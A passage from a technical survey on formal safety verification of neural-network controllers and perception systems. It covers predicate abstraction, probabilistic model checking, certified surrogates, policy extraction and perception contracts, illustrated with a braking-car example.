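- The network chooses the action there.
- The action leads to a state in B.

Ordinary predicate abstraction omits the condition about the network and so keeps many transitions that the policy never takes.

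Each query contains one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking, which searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps, needs a copy for every step. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, a single-copy query contains 128 ReLUs and a 20-step bounded model checking query contains 2,560. To save more time, the tool first lets whole-number variables take any real value and passes this easier query to the network verifier Marabou. If the easier query has no solution, the transition does not exist.

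In 2022, people had to choose the predicates by hand. Too few made each query cover a large region, which is hard for the solver, and too many made the number of abstract states explode. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice with counterexample-guided refinement:

1. Start without predicates and search the abstract model for a path to an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
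2. If there is a path, check whether real states can follow its actions, ignoring the network. If they cannot, add predicates that track the condition that failed.
3. If they can, run the network on the states of one such real path. If it chooses every action on the path, the policy is unsafe.
4. If it chooses a different action somewhere, add predicates that separate the states involved, and start again.

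The last step deals with false alarms that the network causes. Suppose the path requires the action "move" in an abstract state that contains both x = 3 and x = 5. The real path arrives at x = 3, where the network outputs "wait". The abstract model includes the "move" transition only because the network outputs "move" at x = 5. A method called witness splitting then adds the predicate x < 5, which puts x = 3 and x = 5 into different abstract states.

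Step 3 tests only one real path, so it can miss a real violation in that round. Given enough time, the procedure still always ends with the right answer, because the system has finitely many states and every round separates at least two of them.

Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies for moving blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. Witness splitting proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The safety proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours.

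They also wrote the networks as constraints for nuXmv and ran several of its algorithms. nuXmv found violations in all six unsafe policies, in three cases faster than the new method, but it did not prove any policy safe. In the drone experiment, nuXmv could prove properties of systems with much larger networks because tables replaced the neurons in the model it checked. With a table, the size of the network doesn't matter, but the list of inputs must be short. Predicate abstraction can handle many more states, but so far only with small networks.

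### Markov chains and learned policies

Vinzent and colleagues' early work treats random outcomes as nondeterministic, ignoring their probabilities. If a block might fall, a policy counts as safe only if it stays safe when the block falls, however unlikely that is. An engineer may instead want to know the probability of failure.

If the states can be listed, a program can start from an initial state, compute the policy's action, and add the possible next states with their probabilities. Repeating this for each new state gives a Markov chain that contains only states the policy can reach. The tool COOL-MC builds such chains for the probabilistic model checker Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to policies that choose their actions at random. Because the program needs only the policy's outputs, any type of network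 works, provided that the policy's output depends only on the current state.

Suppose the braking car's brakes fail in 1% of periods, the car then drives at 2 metres per second whatever the network commands, and any distance below 1 metre is unsafe. A car that starts in [4, 5) reaches [1, 2) after three periods, with or without a failure. In each later period, a failure takes it below 1 metre, and otherwise it stays in [1, 2). Over 100 periods, 97 of which come after it reaches [1, 2), the probability that the car reaches an unsafe distance is therefore 1 − 0.99⁹⁷, or about 62%.

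Such a figure also depends on what the model of the environment leaves out. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (2025) warns that checks of this kind often suffer from "abstraction-induced blind spots". If the car's model leaves out wet roads, for instance, the 62% is calculated without them.

When positions are continuous, the states cannot be listed. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide them into regions in which the network always chooses the same action. For each action, they add a final layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses that action and positive elsewhere. They then calculate lower and upper bounds on this output over a region. If both bounds are negative, the network always chooses the action there, and if both are positive,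 it never does. Otherwise, they split the region and try again, down to a chosen precision.

This method does not work for policies that choose at random, because the action probabilities can differ from point to point. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) therefore label each transition with a range of probabilities. They describe regions by linear inequalities and use mixed-integer programming to find the lowest and highest probability of each action in each region. This gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

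Such a bound can be loose. Suppose the car's policy is random, and within [1, 2) the chance that the car drives on at 2 metres per second varies from 1% to 3% with its exact position. The model has to include the 3% case at every reading, which gives a bound of 1 − 0.97⁹⁷, or about 95%. If the car spends most of its time where the chance is 1%, the true probability is close to 62%. Dividing the interval into smaller regions would tighten the bound.

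### Probabilities over unlimited time

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends predicate abstraction to random outcomes with no limit on the number of steps. The method bounds the probability of failure from the worst starting state, assuming any remaining free choices also go as badly as possible.

False alarms are harder to detect in this setting because a counterexample is usually a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the permitted limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the abstract model has two unsafe paths with a probability of 8% each, for a total of 16%. If the two paths require different real starting states, the risk from each state is only 8%, and the policy is within the limit. The tool then adds predicates that separate the two starting states.

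Vinzent and colleagues ran the method on 32 policies, again with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes. In 16 cases it narrowed the probability of failure to a range of at most 5 percentage points. For one policy that moves four blocks, it calculated a range of 37% to 41% in 18 seconds. The probability was at least 95% in 10 of those 16 cases, and the lowest range was 17% to 19%. These policies are far from safe, so the experiments do not show whether the method could confirm the very small probabilities that a safety-critical system would need. On the package-delivery problem, it established only that the probability of failure was at least 10%.

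For comparison, they translated the systems for five probabilistic model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. Some of these tools do not accept real-valued variables, so the translation had to round the numbers in the network, which may change its decisions. All but one of the runs exceeded the time or memory limit. The exception was a Storm run that took 180 seconds on a case predicate abstraction solved in less than 80. Every model checker had to work through the network's neurons itself, so the comparison does not show how well tools such as COOL-MC, which run the network outside the model checker, would do on these problems.

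## When can a simpler model replace the network or the physics?

If a network is too large or a plant's equations are too awkward for a tool, engineers can analyse a simpler model in its place, called a surrogate. Dividing the road into cells also simplifies the car, but the cell model includes all the car's runs by construction. A surrogate such as a fitted curve usually gives slightly wrong values almost everywhere, so a proof about it carries over to the original only if engineers also bound its error.

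### The transfer argument

Let f be the function to be replaced, which can be the controller or the right-hand side of the plant's differential equation, and let g be its surrogate. The argument needs two premises:

1. For every state x in a region R, f(x) and g(x) differ by at most e.
2. Suppose the system uses g(x) + d in place of f(x), where the disturbance d can take any value between −e and e at any moment. Every run from a permitted starting state is then safe and stays in R.

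If both hold, the original system is safe. While its state is in R, the difference d = f(x) − g(x) is within the limits. The original run is therefore one of the disturbed runs, so it never leaves R and the bound always applies. An unsafe disturbed run doesn't prove that the original system is unsafe, because the original system may never produce that run.

For the braking car, we can try to replace the network between 1 and 5 metres with the straight line g(x) = 0.5(x − 1). The line matches the network at both ends and is too low in between. The maximum error is 1 metre per second, at x = 3, where the network outputs 2 and the line gives 1. In the worst case d is 1 in every period, and the next position is

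x − 0.5(0.5(x − 1) + 1) = 0.75x − 0.25.

From 4 metres, the readings are then 4, 2.75, 1.81, 1.11 and 0.58. The last one is outside the region where the bound holds, so the proof stops, although the real car never comes within 1 metre of the wall. Extending the region to the wall does not help. The error is still at most 1 there, but the next two readings are 0.19 and −0.11, and the negative reading is a false alarm.

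A better fit does not help either. Raising the line by 0.5 halves the maximum error, but the line plus its error bound still gives the same top speed, so the worst case is unchanged.

The problem is that a single bound applies the error at 3 metres to the whole road. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* that the bound can vary from region to region. Two bounds are enough for the car. For readings between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, the original line is wrong by at most 0.25, and the next reading is again between 0.5 and 1.5. For readings between 1.5 and 5 metres, the error is at most 1, and the next reading is between 0.875 and 4.5. The car therefore always stays at least 0.5 metres from the wall.

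### Errors measured on samples

The first premise covers every state in the region, so measuring the error at a few points does not establish it. Suppose an engineer checks the line at 1, 2, 4 and 5 metres. The largest error at those points is 0.5, and an analysis with e = 0.5 would wrongly show that the car is at least 2.25 metres from the wall after two periods. A car that starts at 4 metres is only 2 metres away by then.

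Mathiesen and colleagues found this problem in a network trained to predict 50 successive states of a small dynamical system. Its mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002, but their verifier found 29 states at which the error exceeded the tolerance of 0.1. The verifier proved that the error stays within the tolerance on 99.03% of the region. A safety proof could still use that part, provided the system never leaves it.

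### Neural Abstractions

In the work of Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, the network is the simple model, and it replaces the physics. One of their examples is a water tank whose level x follows dx/dt = 1.5 − √x. The slope of √x is infinite at x = 0, which defeats tools such as Flow* that rely on derivatives. A small ReLU network has no such problem. The method builds one as follows:

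1. Sample states in the region, calculate f at each, and train a small ReLU network N to match these values.
2. Choose an error bound e, for instance slightly more than the largest error on the samples.
3. Ask dReal, an SMT solver that can handle roots, exponentials and trigonometric functions, for a state in the region where f and N differ by more than e.
4. If dReal finds one, add it and some nearby states to the training data, and train again.
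5. If dReal shows that there is none, the bound holds throughout the region.

Here the samples give only a candidate bound e, which the solver then proves. The surrogate is dx/dt = N(x) + d, with d no larger than e. If the original model already has a disturbance, e must cover that as well.

The next step turns this equation into a hybrid automaton. Each possible pattern of active and inactive ReLUs applies in one region, where N is affine (a linear function plus a constant). Each region becomes a mode, and the automaton can switch between neighbouring modes. The braking car's network would give three modes. In the middle one, between 1 and 3 metres, a surrogate dx/dt = −N(x) + d becomes dx/dt = −(x − 1) + d.

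A network with 26 neurons has about 67 million activation patterns, but no state can produce most of them. The conversion goes through the neurons one at a time and uses linear programs to discard the impossible combinations. For a jet-engine model of this size, only 8 modes remained. SpaceEx, a reachability tool for automata with affine dynamics, then analyses the result.

Abate and colleagues compared this method with running Flow* directly on the original equations. Times are in seconds and include training and certifying the network.

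| Model | State variables | Time covered | Hidden neurons | Modes | Neural abstraction with SpaceEx | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 1.5 | 10 + 16 | 8 | Proved, 215 | Proved, 1.3 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 2.0 | 12 | 29 | Proved, 219 | Proved, 62 |
| Exponential | 2 | 1.0 | 14 + 14 | 12 | Proved, 308 | Sets grew too large |
| Water tank | 1 | 2.0 | 12 | 6 | Proved, 49 | No result |
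| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 10 | 12 | Proved, 19 | No result |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 12 + 10 | 32 | Proved, 59 | No result |

Flow* was much faster on the first two models, so the method is mainly useful for equations that other tools cannot handle. The last three models all have infinite slopes somewhere in the region.

All six models are small and run for a short time. Longer runs are harder partly because the disturbance acts throughout. If the dynamics are dx/dt = x, for example, a disturbance of at most 0.1 can shift the state by 1.9 within 3 seconds. According to Abate and colleagues, larger models are difficult because the SMT solver performs poorly with many variables and SpaceEx performs poorly with many modes.

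### Coarser surrogates and faster certificates

*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares affine pieces with two alternatives, networks whose output is constant in each region and smooth sigmoid networks. Each kind needs a different reachability tool. The table gives averages over ten runs on the model Non-Lipschitz 2. The error is the sum of the bounds for the two variables, and times are in seconds.

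| Surrogate | Tool | Error bound | Modes | Time for reachable sets | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pieces | PHAVer | 1.97 | 73 | 16 | 33 |
| Affine pieces | SpaceEx | 0.12 | 24 | 4 | 86 |
| Sigmoid | Flow* | 0.08 | 1 | 266 | 368 |

The constant pieces were quickest overall, but an error of 1.97 is very large for this model, since neither variable changes faster than 2 units per second in the region. Edwards and colleagues reduce the problem by certifying a separate bound for each mode, which is often much smaller than the global one. They computed reachable sets for one second but did not check a safety property, so the experiments do not show what such a coarse surrogate could prove.

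The method also extends to a water-tank model with six variables, where it took 426 seconds on average with affine pieces. In another test, the plant's equations were a trained network with three hidden layers. Flow* took 205 seconds to analyse the original network. SpaceEx took 0.04 seconds to analyse an affine surrogate, after about 18 seconds to build and certify it.

Mathiesen and colleagues removed dReal from the process. They divide the region into boxes and enclose f in each box between two parallel linear functions. The network verifier Marabou can then check the error using only linear arithmetic. If it finds a violation that exists only because of the enclosure, the method splits the box and checks again.

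For a water-tank surrogate with three layers of 64 neurons, the new method certified the error bound in 0.56 seconds, compared with 459 seconds for dReal. With networks of this size, dReal exceeded its one-hour limit on eight of ten models, while the new method certified all ten. The largest, a spacecraft model with seven variables, took 95 seconds. These times cover only the error bound, and a network with 192 neurons could still produce more modes than SpaceEx can handle.

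The same technique can certify a small network as a surrogate for a large one. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 67,000 parameters to imitate one with 4.2 million, and proved that their outputs never differ by more than 0.6 in the region. The proof took 89 hours and used about 3.5 million boxes.

### Polynomials in place of the controller

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, replace a neural controller with a polynomial because reachability tools based on Taylor models can process polynomials directly. They use Bernstein polynomials, which need only the network's outputs at evenly spaced points. For one input t, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the polynomial of degree n is

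B(t) = Σ f(k/n)·C(n, k)·tᵏ·(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the braking car between 1 and 5 metres, degree 1 gives exactly the line 0.5(x − 1). Degree 2 also uses the network's output at 3 metres and halves the maximum error to 0.5.

ReachNN's error bound is proved, even though it can use samples. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The tool calculates L from the network's weights and the range of each neuron. For the braking car, L = 1 is valid because the speed never changes by more than 1 metre per second for each metre.

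A general theorem about Bernstein polynomials then gives an error bound of (L/2)·(width of the interval)/√n. For the line, this bound is 2, which is twice the true error. To get a tighter bound, ReachNN divides the interval into cells, measures the error at the centre of each, and adds L times the cell width to the largest of these errors. The added term accounts for how much larger the error could be between the sample points.

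| Cells between 1 and 5 metres | Largest error at a centre | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 40 | 0.975 | 1.075 |
| 400 | 0.9975 | 1.0075 |

As with lookup tables, the number of cells multiplies with every input, reaching 100 million for four inputs with 100 cells each.

ReachNN fits a new polynomial in every control period, over a box around the current set of states. This would avoid most of the problems that the line caused in the car example, because the car's true positions at each reading fill an interval on which the network is a straight line.

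In one benchmark, a plant with two variables had to reach a goal after 35 control periods. ReachNN proved this for a ReLU controller, a sigmoid controller and one that mixed ReLU and tanh, but not for a pure tanh controller. The ReLU proof took 3,184 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for Sherlock, a tool designed for ReLU networks. Neither Sherlock nor Verisig could analyse the mixed controller.

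### Using the simple model itself

The surrogate needs no error bound if it controls the real system in place of the network. If the braking car used the line 0.5(x − 1) as its controller, it would move from x to 0.75x + 0.25 in each control period. This would cut its distance to the 1-metre mark by a quarter each time, so it would never reach the wall. The network is then used only to fit the surrogate, and differences between the two affect performance but not the proof. A polynomial fitted for a single control period cannot replace the network in this way, because it is valid only near the states for which the tool built it.

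*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) replaces the network with a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of comparisons such as "is x at least 3?". Its algorithm, VIPER, first records what the network does in the states it visits and trains a tree on these examples. The tree's mistakes can lead it into states that the network would never have visited, so VIPER then lets the tree act, looks up what the network would do in each state the tree reaches, and retrains on all the examples. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm.

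For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored as well as the network. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Bastani and colleagues checked how far a game state could change before the tree changed its action, which took less than 3 seconds per state. For a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on each of four states and ran out of time on a fifth state.

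They also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which the player must keep a ball in the air. Both the network and the tree played perfectly in tests, but the SMT solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not make this mistake, although nobody knows whether it makes others.

Bastani and colleagues found two repairs: adding a node at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses, by showing that a ball in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps.

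VIPER gives no proved limit on how often, or where, the tree and the network disagree, so none of these results apply to the network. The tree can also perform worse than the network. Suppose the braking car uses a tree that drives at 2 metres per second from 3 metres or more, drives at 1 metre per second between 2 and 3 metres, and otherwise stops. A short calculation shows that the car never comes closer than 1.5 metres to the wall, whereas the network brings it within 1.1 metres. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) points out that a small tree trained to imitate a complex policy can perform poorly because it uses its few nodes badly. Its method instead searches for good small trees directly, using a known model of the environment.

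### When the network stays in charge

Some engineers verify a decision tree but still want to use the network it approximates. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for teams of drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. For teams of five, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test samples. The model checker PRISM calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, below the permitted 1%.

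To carry this over to the networks, one can add up the chances of a disagreement in each of an episode's 200 steps. The collision probability p for the networks then satisfies

p ≤ 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2.

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is useless, because no probability exceeds 1. The bound would fall below 1% only if the trees disagreed with the networks in at most 0.0035% of decisions.

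They therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. This is good evidence for drones that start in random positions, as the simulated drones did, but it comes from testing rather than formal verification. Even the figure for the trees is partly an estimate, because PRISM analysed the drones in pairs and used recorded behaviour to represent the others.

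### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. If the network only accepts or rejects sequences, a finite automaton can sometimes replace it, and a model checker can analyse the automaton directly.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extract such automata with L*, a classic learning algorithm that needs answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a particular sequence, which can be answered by running the network. The second, harder question is whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every possible sequence. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by grouping the network's states into a few clusters, which gives a second automaton. When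 the two automata disagree on a sequence, running the network on it shows which is wrong, and the researchers then correct the proposed automaton or split a cluster.

The process stops when the two automata agree, but both could still differ from the network. The error is unknown in general, although tests can estimate it. For networks trained on random languages with three letters and ten automaton states, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences, including sequences of 1,000 symbols.

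The method is also good at finding faults, since it confirms every counterexample on the network itself. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that this network also accepted the invalid address "25.net". The method never found a good automaton for the network, and a candidate with 134 states did little better than guessing.

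In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues check the specification while learning the automaton. If a proposed automaton violates it, they run the offending sequence through the network, and the result either confirms a fault in the network or is used to improve the automaton. If the automaton satisfies the specification, they compare it with the network on random sequences, so the guarantee is only statistical. If about 4,600 random sequences produced no error, this would show with 99% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of sequences drawn in the same way produce one. A rare sequence could still cause a failure, and an attacker could look for one.

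An engineer could use the automaton instead of the network, as with a decision tree, and anything proved about the automaton would then hold exactly for the system in use. But some tasks, such as matching brackets nested to any depth, need unlimited memory, which a finite automaton doesn't have. The best automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted for this task worked only up to a depth of 8.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract grammars that can describe unlimited nesting. Their method needs only the network's yes-or-no decisions, so it also works on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It estimates from samples how far the network departs from such a grammar, which again leaves the worst case unknown.

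## How are cameras and other perception networks represented?

The networks described so far receive a few numbers, such as a distance and a speed. Many real systems start from a camera image instead, which a perception network turns into an estimate of the state for the controller. To analyse the whole control loop, a verifier would need a formula for all the images that the camera could record in each physical state. One state can produce many images, because the picture of a road from a given spot also depends on the light, the weather and the road surface. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, consider it impossible to describe these images formally, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) finds no established method for doing so.

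Robustness proofs, such as those for the image networks in VNN-COMP, do not show which photographs a car's camera might take 4 metres from a wall.

The size of camera images adds to the difficulty. LaneNet, a widely used network for finding lane markings, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, so each input contains about 393,000 numbers. For very simple scenes, researchers have written out the camera's geometry as equations. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) wrote that the largest images they knew of in such a study were black and white and measured 16 by 16 pixels. For richer scenes, researchers replace the camera, or the camera and the perception network together, with something simpler.

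### Bounding the error

The simplest replacement ignores the images and keeps only the error in the estimate. Suppose the braking car gets its distance from a camera, and the reading y is never more than e metres away from the true distance x. The car now drives at N(y), which is at most y − 1 if y is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The worst reading is the highest one, x + e. If x is at least 1 − e, the next position is therefore at least

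x − 0.5(x + e − 1) = 0.5x + 0.5(1 − e) ≥ 1 − e.

So x ≥ 1 − e is an invariant, and the car never reaches the wall if e is below 1. With e = 0.3, it stays at least 0.7 metres away. If the readings are always 1.2 metres too high, a car that starts at 4 metres moves to 3, 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.1 metres and then hits the wall.

This proof allows any error up to e at every reading, so it still holds if the errors in successive frames are related, for instance because the same glare affects all of them.

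A perception contract generalises the idea by assigning a set of permitted estimates M(x) to each state x. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, require two things of it:

- Conformance: in every state covered by the invariant and every environment considered, the perception network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the next state still satisfies the invariant.

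For the braking car, M(x) is the interval from x − e to x + e, and the calculation above proves correctness. Conformance concerns real images, so the original problem still applies to it.

Hsieh and colleagues start from the safety requirement and work out how much error it allows. They applied their method to a simulated vehicle that uses LaneNet to stay in its lane:

1. Divide the vehicle's positions and headings into cells.
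2. In each cell, fit a linear function to the network's estimates, which captures any systematic bias.
3. Use a solver to find how far an estimate can lie from this function without making the vehicle's tracking error grow.
4. Run the network on test images and count how many estimates stay within that distance.

The program checker CBMC then verified the controller's code with the permitted estimates in place of the network. In the last, purely statistical step, Hsieh and colleagues used at least 300 images per cell, which gives 90% confidence that the true share of permitted estimates is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the observed share. Even if every estimate from 300 images were permitted, the test would show only, with the same confidence, that the true share is at least 93.8%. They warn that this share is not the probability that the vehicle is safe, because a real vehicle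 may encounter states and conditions in different proportions from the test images.

The scores were poor in the middle of the lane because a vehicle with almost no tracking error can only get worse, so hardly any estimate counts as permitted there. Astorga and colleagues solved this by allowing small tracking errors to grow up to a fixed threshold. They learned contracts as decision trees from 24,144 pairs of true and estimated positions, taken from simulated roads by day and at dawn. All the training estimates were safe in 30 of 40 regions, and for a car at constant speed the method found a contract that covered them in each of those 30. On new simulated drives, these contracts correctly classified 99.9% of estimates as safe or unsafe.

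These contracts are not fully proved correct either. Astorga and colleagues accepted a contract when the solver returned only false counterexamples, and they acknowledge that this is not strictly a proof. They consider proving conformance infeasible because it would require formally specifying which images belong to which states.

A contract can also be used to correct the readings while the system runs. Miao and colleagues compute the set of true states that could have produced each estimate, and let the controller act on the riskiest one. The braking car would subtract e from every reading. The corrected reading is never above the true distance, so the car stays at least 1 metre from the wall for any e, although it may stop as far as 1 + 2e metres away.

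In simulations of a vision-based cruise control, this correction restored safety in 33 of 45 scenarios that were unsafe without it. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned contract did not conform to the real perception network.

### Generating the images

Another approach keeps the perception network and replaces only the camera. Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for an aircraft taxiing down a runway. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. It takes the aircraft's position across the runway, its heading, and two numbers that represent the variation between images taken in the same state, and it produces a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels.

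The generator and the perception network form one network that takes four numbers instead of an image, so ordinary verifiers can analyse it. Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a smaller generator to imitate the GAN. They then divided the starting positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts within a large region of that grid.

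The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Extending it to the camera using the transfer argument for surrogates would require a bound on the difference between generated and real images in every state, and nobody knows how to prove such a bound.

Researchers can at least measure the difference on samples. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) did this for Cai and colleagues' emergency-braking benchmark, in which a car must stop before it reaches an obstacle. They used a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The benchmark's grey GAN, with 430,000 parameters, scored 0.449 on new simulator images, while their own generator, which they call a world model, scored 0.713 with 30,000.

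The world model's extra inputs stand for physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions, whereas the GAN's extra inputs have no physical meaning. In both cases the verifier lets the extra inputs take any permitted values at every step, so its proofs do not depend on successive images varying independently.

The benchmark has 10,000 cells of starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. The table gives the number of cells in each category. "Unsafe" means that the tool found a failing run from somewhere in the cell.

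| Image generator | Analysis by | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unsettled | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller. Even full braking, which slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, could not stop it in time from about 32% of the starting states. The analysis had not yet reached 1,822 of the 1,825 unsettled cells.

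The colour results use a smaller perception network than the original benchmark, whose network uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers. With an attention network of the original size, the tool proved only 10 cells safe in about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 120 cells for the smaller network. But the larger network was more than twice as accurate, so engineers may have to choose between better perception and a feasible proof.

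All the world models learned from simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues note that no formal guarantee connects them to a real camera.

### Networks that divide space into percepts

Rui Yan, Marta Kwiatkowska, David Parker and colleagues have developed models in which the perception network reads the physical state directly. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) defines a game between two agents with opposite goals in a continuous environment. Each agent has a network that turns the state of the environment into one of finitely many symbols, called percepts. Explicit rules update the agent's own state using the percept rather than the exact position.

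In one example, a vehicle looks for a parking spot in a square of 4 by 4 units, and its network reports which of 16 grid cells the vehicle is in. A program can work backwards through such a network to find all the positions that produce each report, or percept. For a parking network in *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), this gives a map of 62 polygons, each labelled with one of the 16 percepts. A perfect network's map would need only 16 squares. The analysis uses the trained network's map, including any places where the network reports the wrong cell.

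The percept is the same throughout each polygon, which reduces perception to finitely many cases. The vehicle observes only its percepts, not its exact position, so the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The vehicle therefore has to plan with a belief, which gives a probability for each position it might be in.

*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) adds an opponent who knows the full state. The paper applies the model to a vehicle that meets a pedestrian and to a pursuit. This assumption is cautious, because anything an agent can guarantee against a fully informed opponent, it can also guarantee against a less informed one.

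These maps are exact for the network, but they assume that the position alone determines the percept. With a camera, the same position can produce many images and therefore different percepts. The model would then need extra variables for the scene, or a probability for each percept. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) cites work by Calinescu and colleagues that extracts such probabilities from networks using robustness verifiers.

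### Confusion matrices as Markov chains

The probabilities can also come from test images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used this method for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps to guide aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues grouped the distances into five classes and the headings into three, then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. A confusion matrix records how often each true class led to each estimate. This is the matrix for the heading:

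| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each number by its row total gives a probability. For example, the network mistakes a straight heading for a left one with probability 2,139/7,035, or about 30%. At each step, the Markov chain samples an estimate from the row for the true state, applies the controller's rule to that estimate, and updates the aircraft's state.

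With the published probabilities, an aircraft that is on the centre line and heading straight correctly continues straight 61% of the time, turns right 27% of the time and turns left 12% of the time. After a right turn, it is to the right of the line and heading right. There is then a 3.7% chance that the next estimates make it turn right again, which would exceed the permitted angle of 35 degrees. The probability of failing in this way within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

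The model checker PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such paths, and it took less than 0.1 seconds to check one property over 30 steps. The size of the chain depends on the number of classes, not on the network or the images, so the method works for perception networks far too large for any network verifier.

The probabilities are only estimates. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the estimate "right", so the chain gives this mistake a probability of zero. The true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

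Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure. This calculation did not get beyond four steps within two hours, even after they removed the mistakes that never occurred in the data. For longer runs, PRISM calculates the probability exactly but from estimated numbers, and nobody has calculated how much errors in those estimates could change the result.

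### Bright and dark images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the aircraft will encounter the same mix of images as in the test data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) examined this assumption by sorting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones.

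Each kind of light has its own Markov chain, which is used to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps. The aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and heading straight, and the figures are for the worst starting distribution that meets this condition.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
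| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure applies to an aircraft whose images vary randomly between bright and dark from one step to the next, in the same proportions as in the data. It is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

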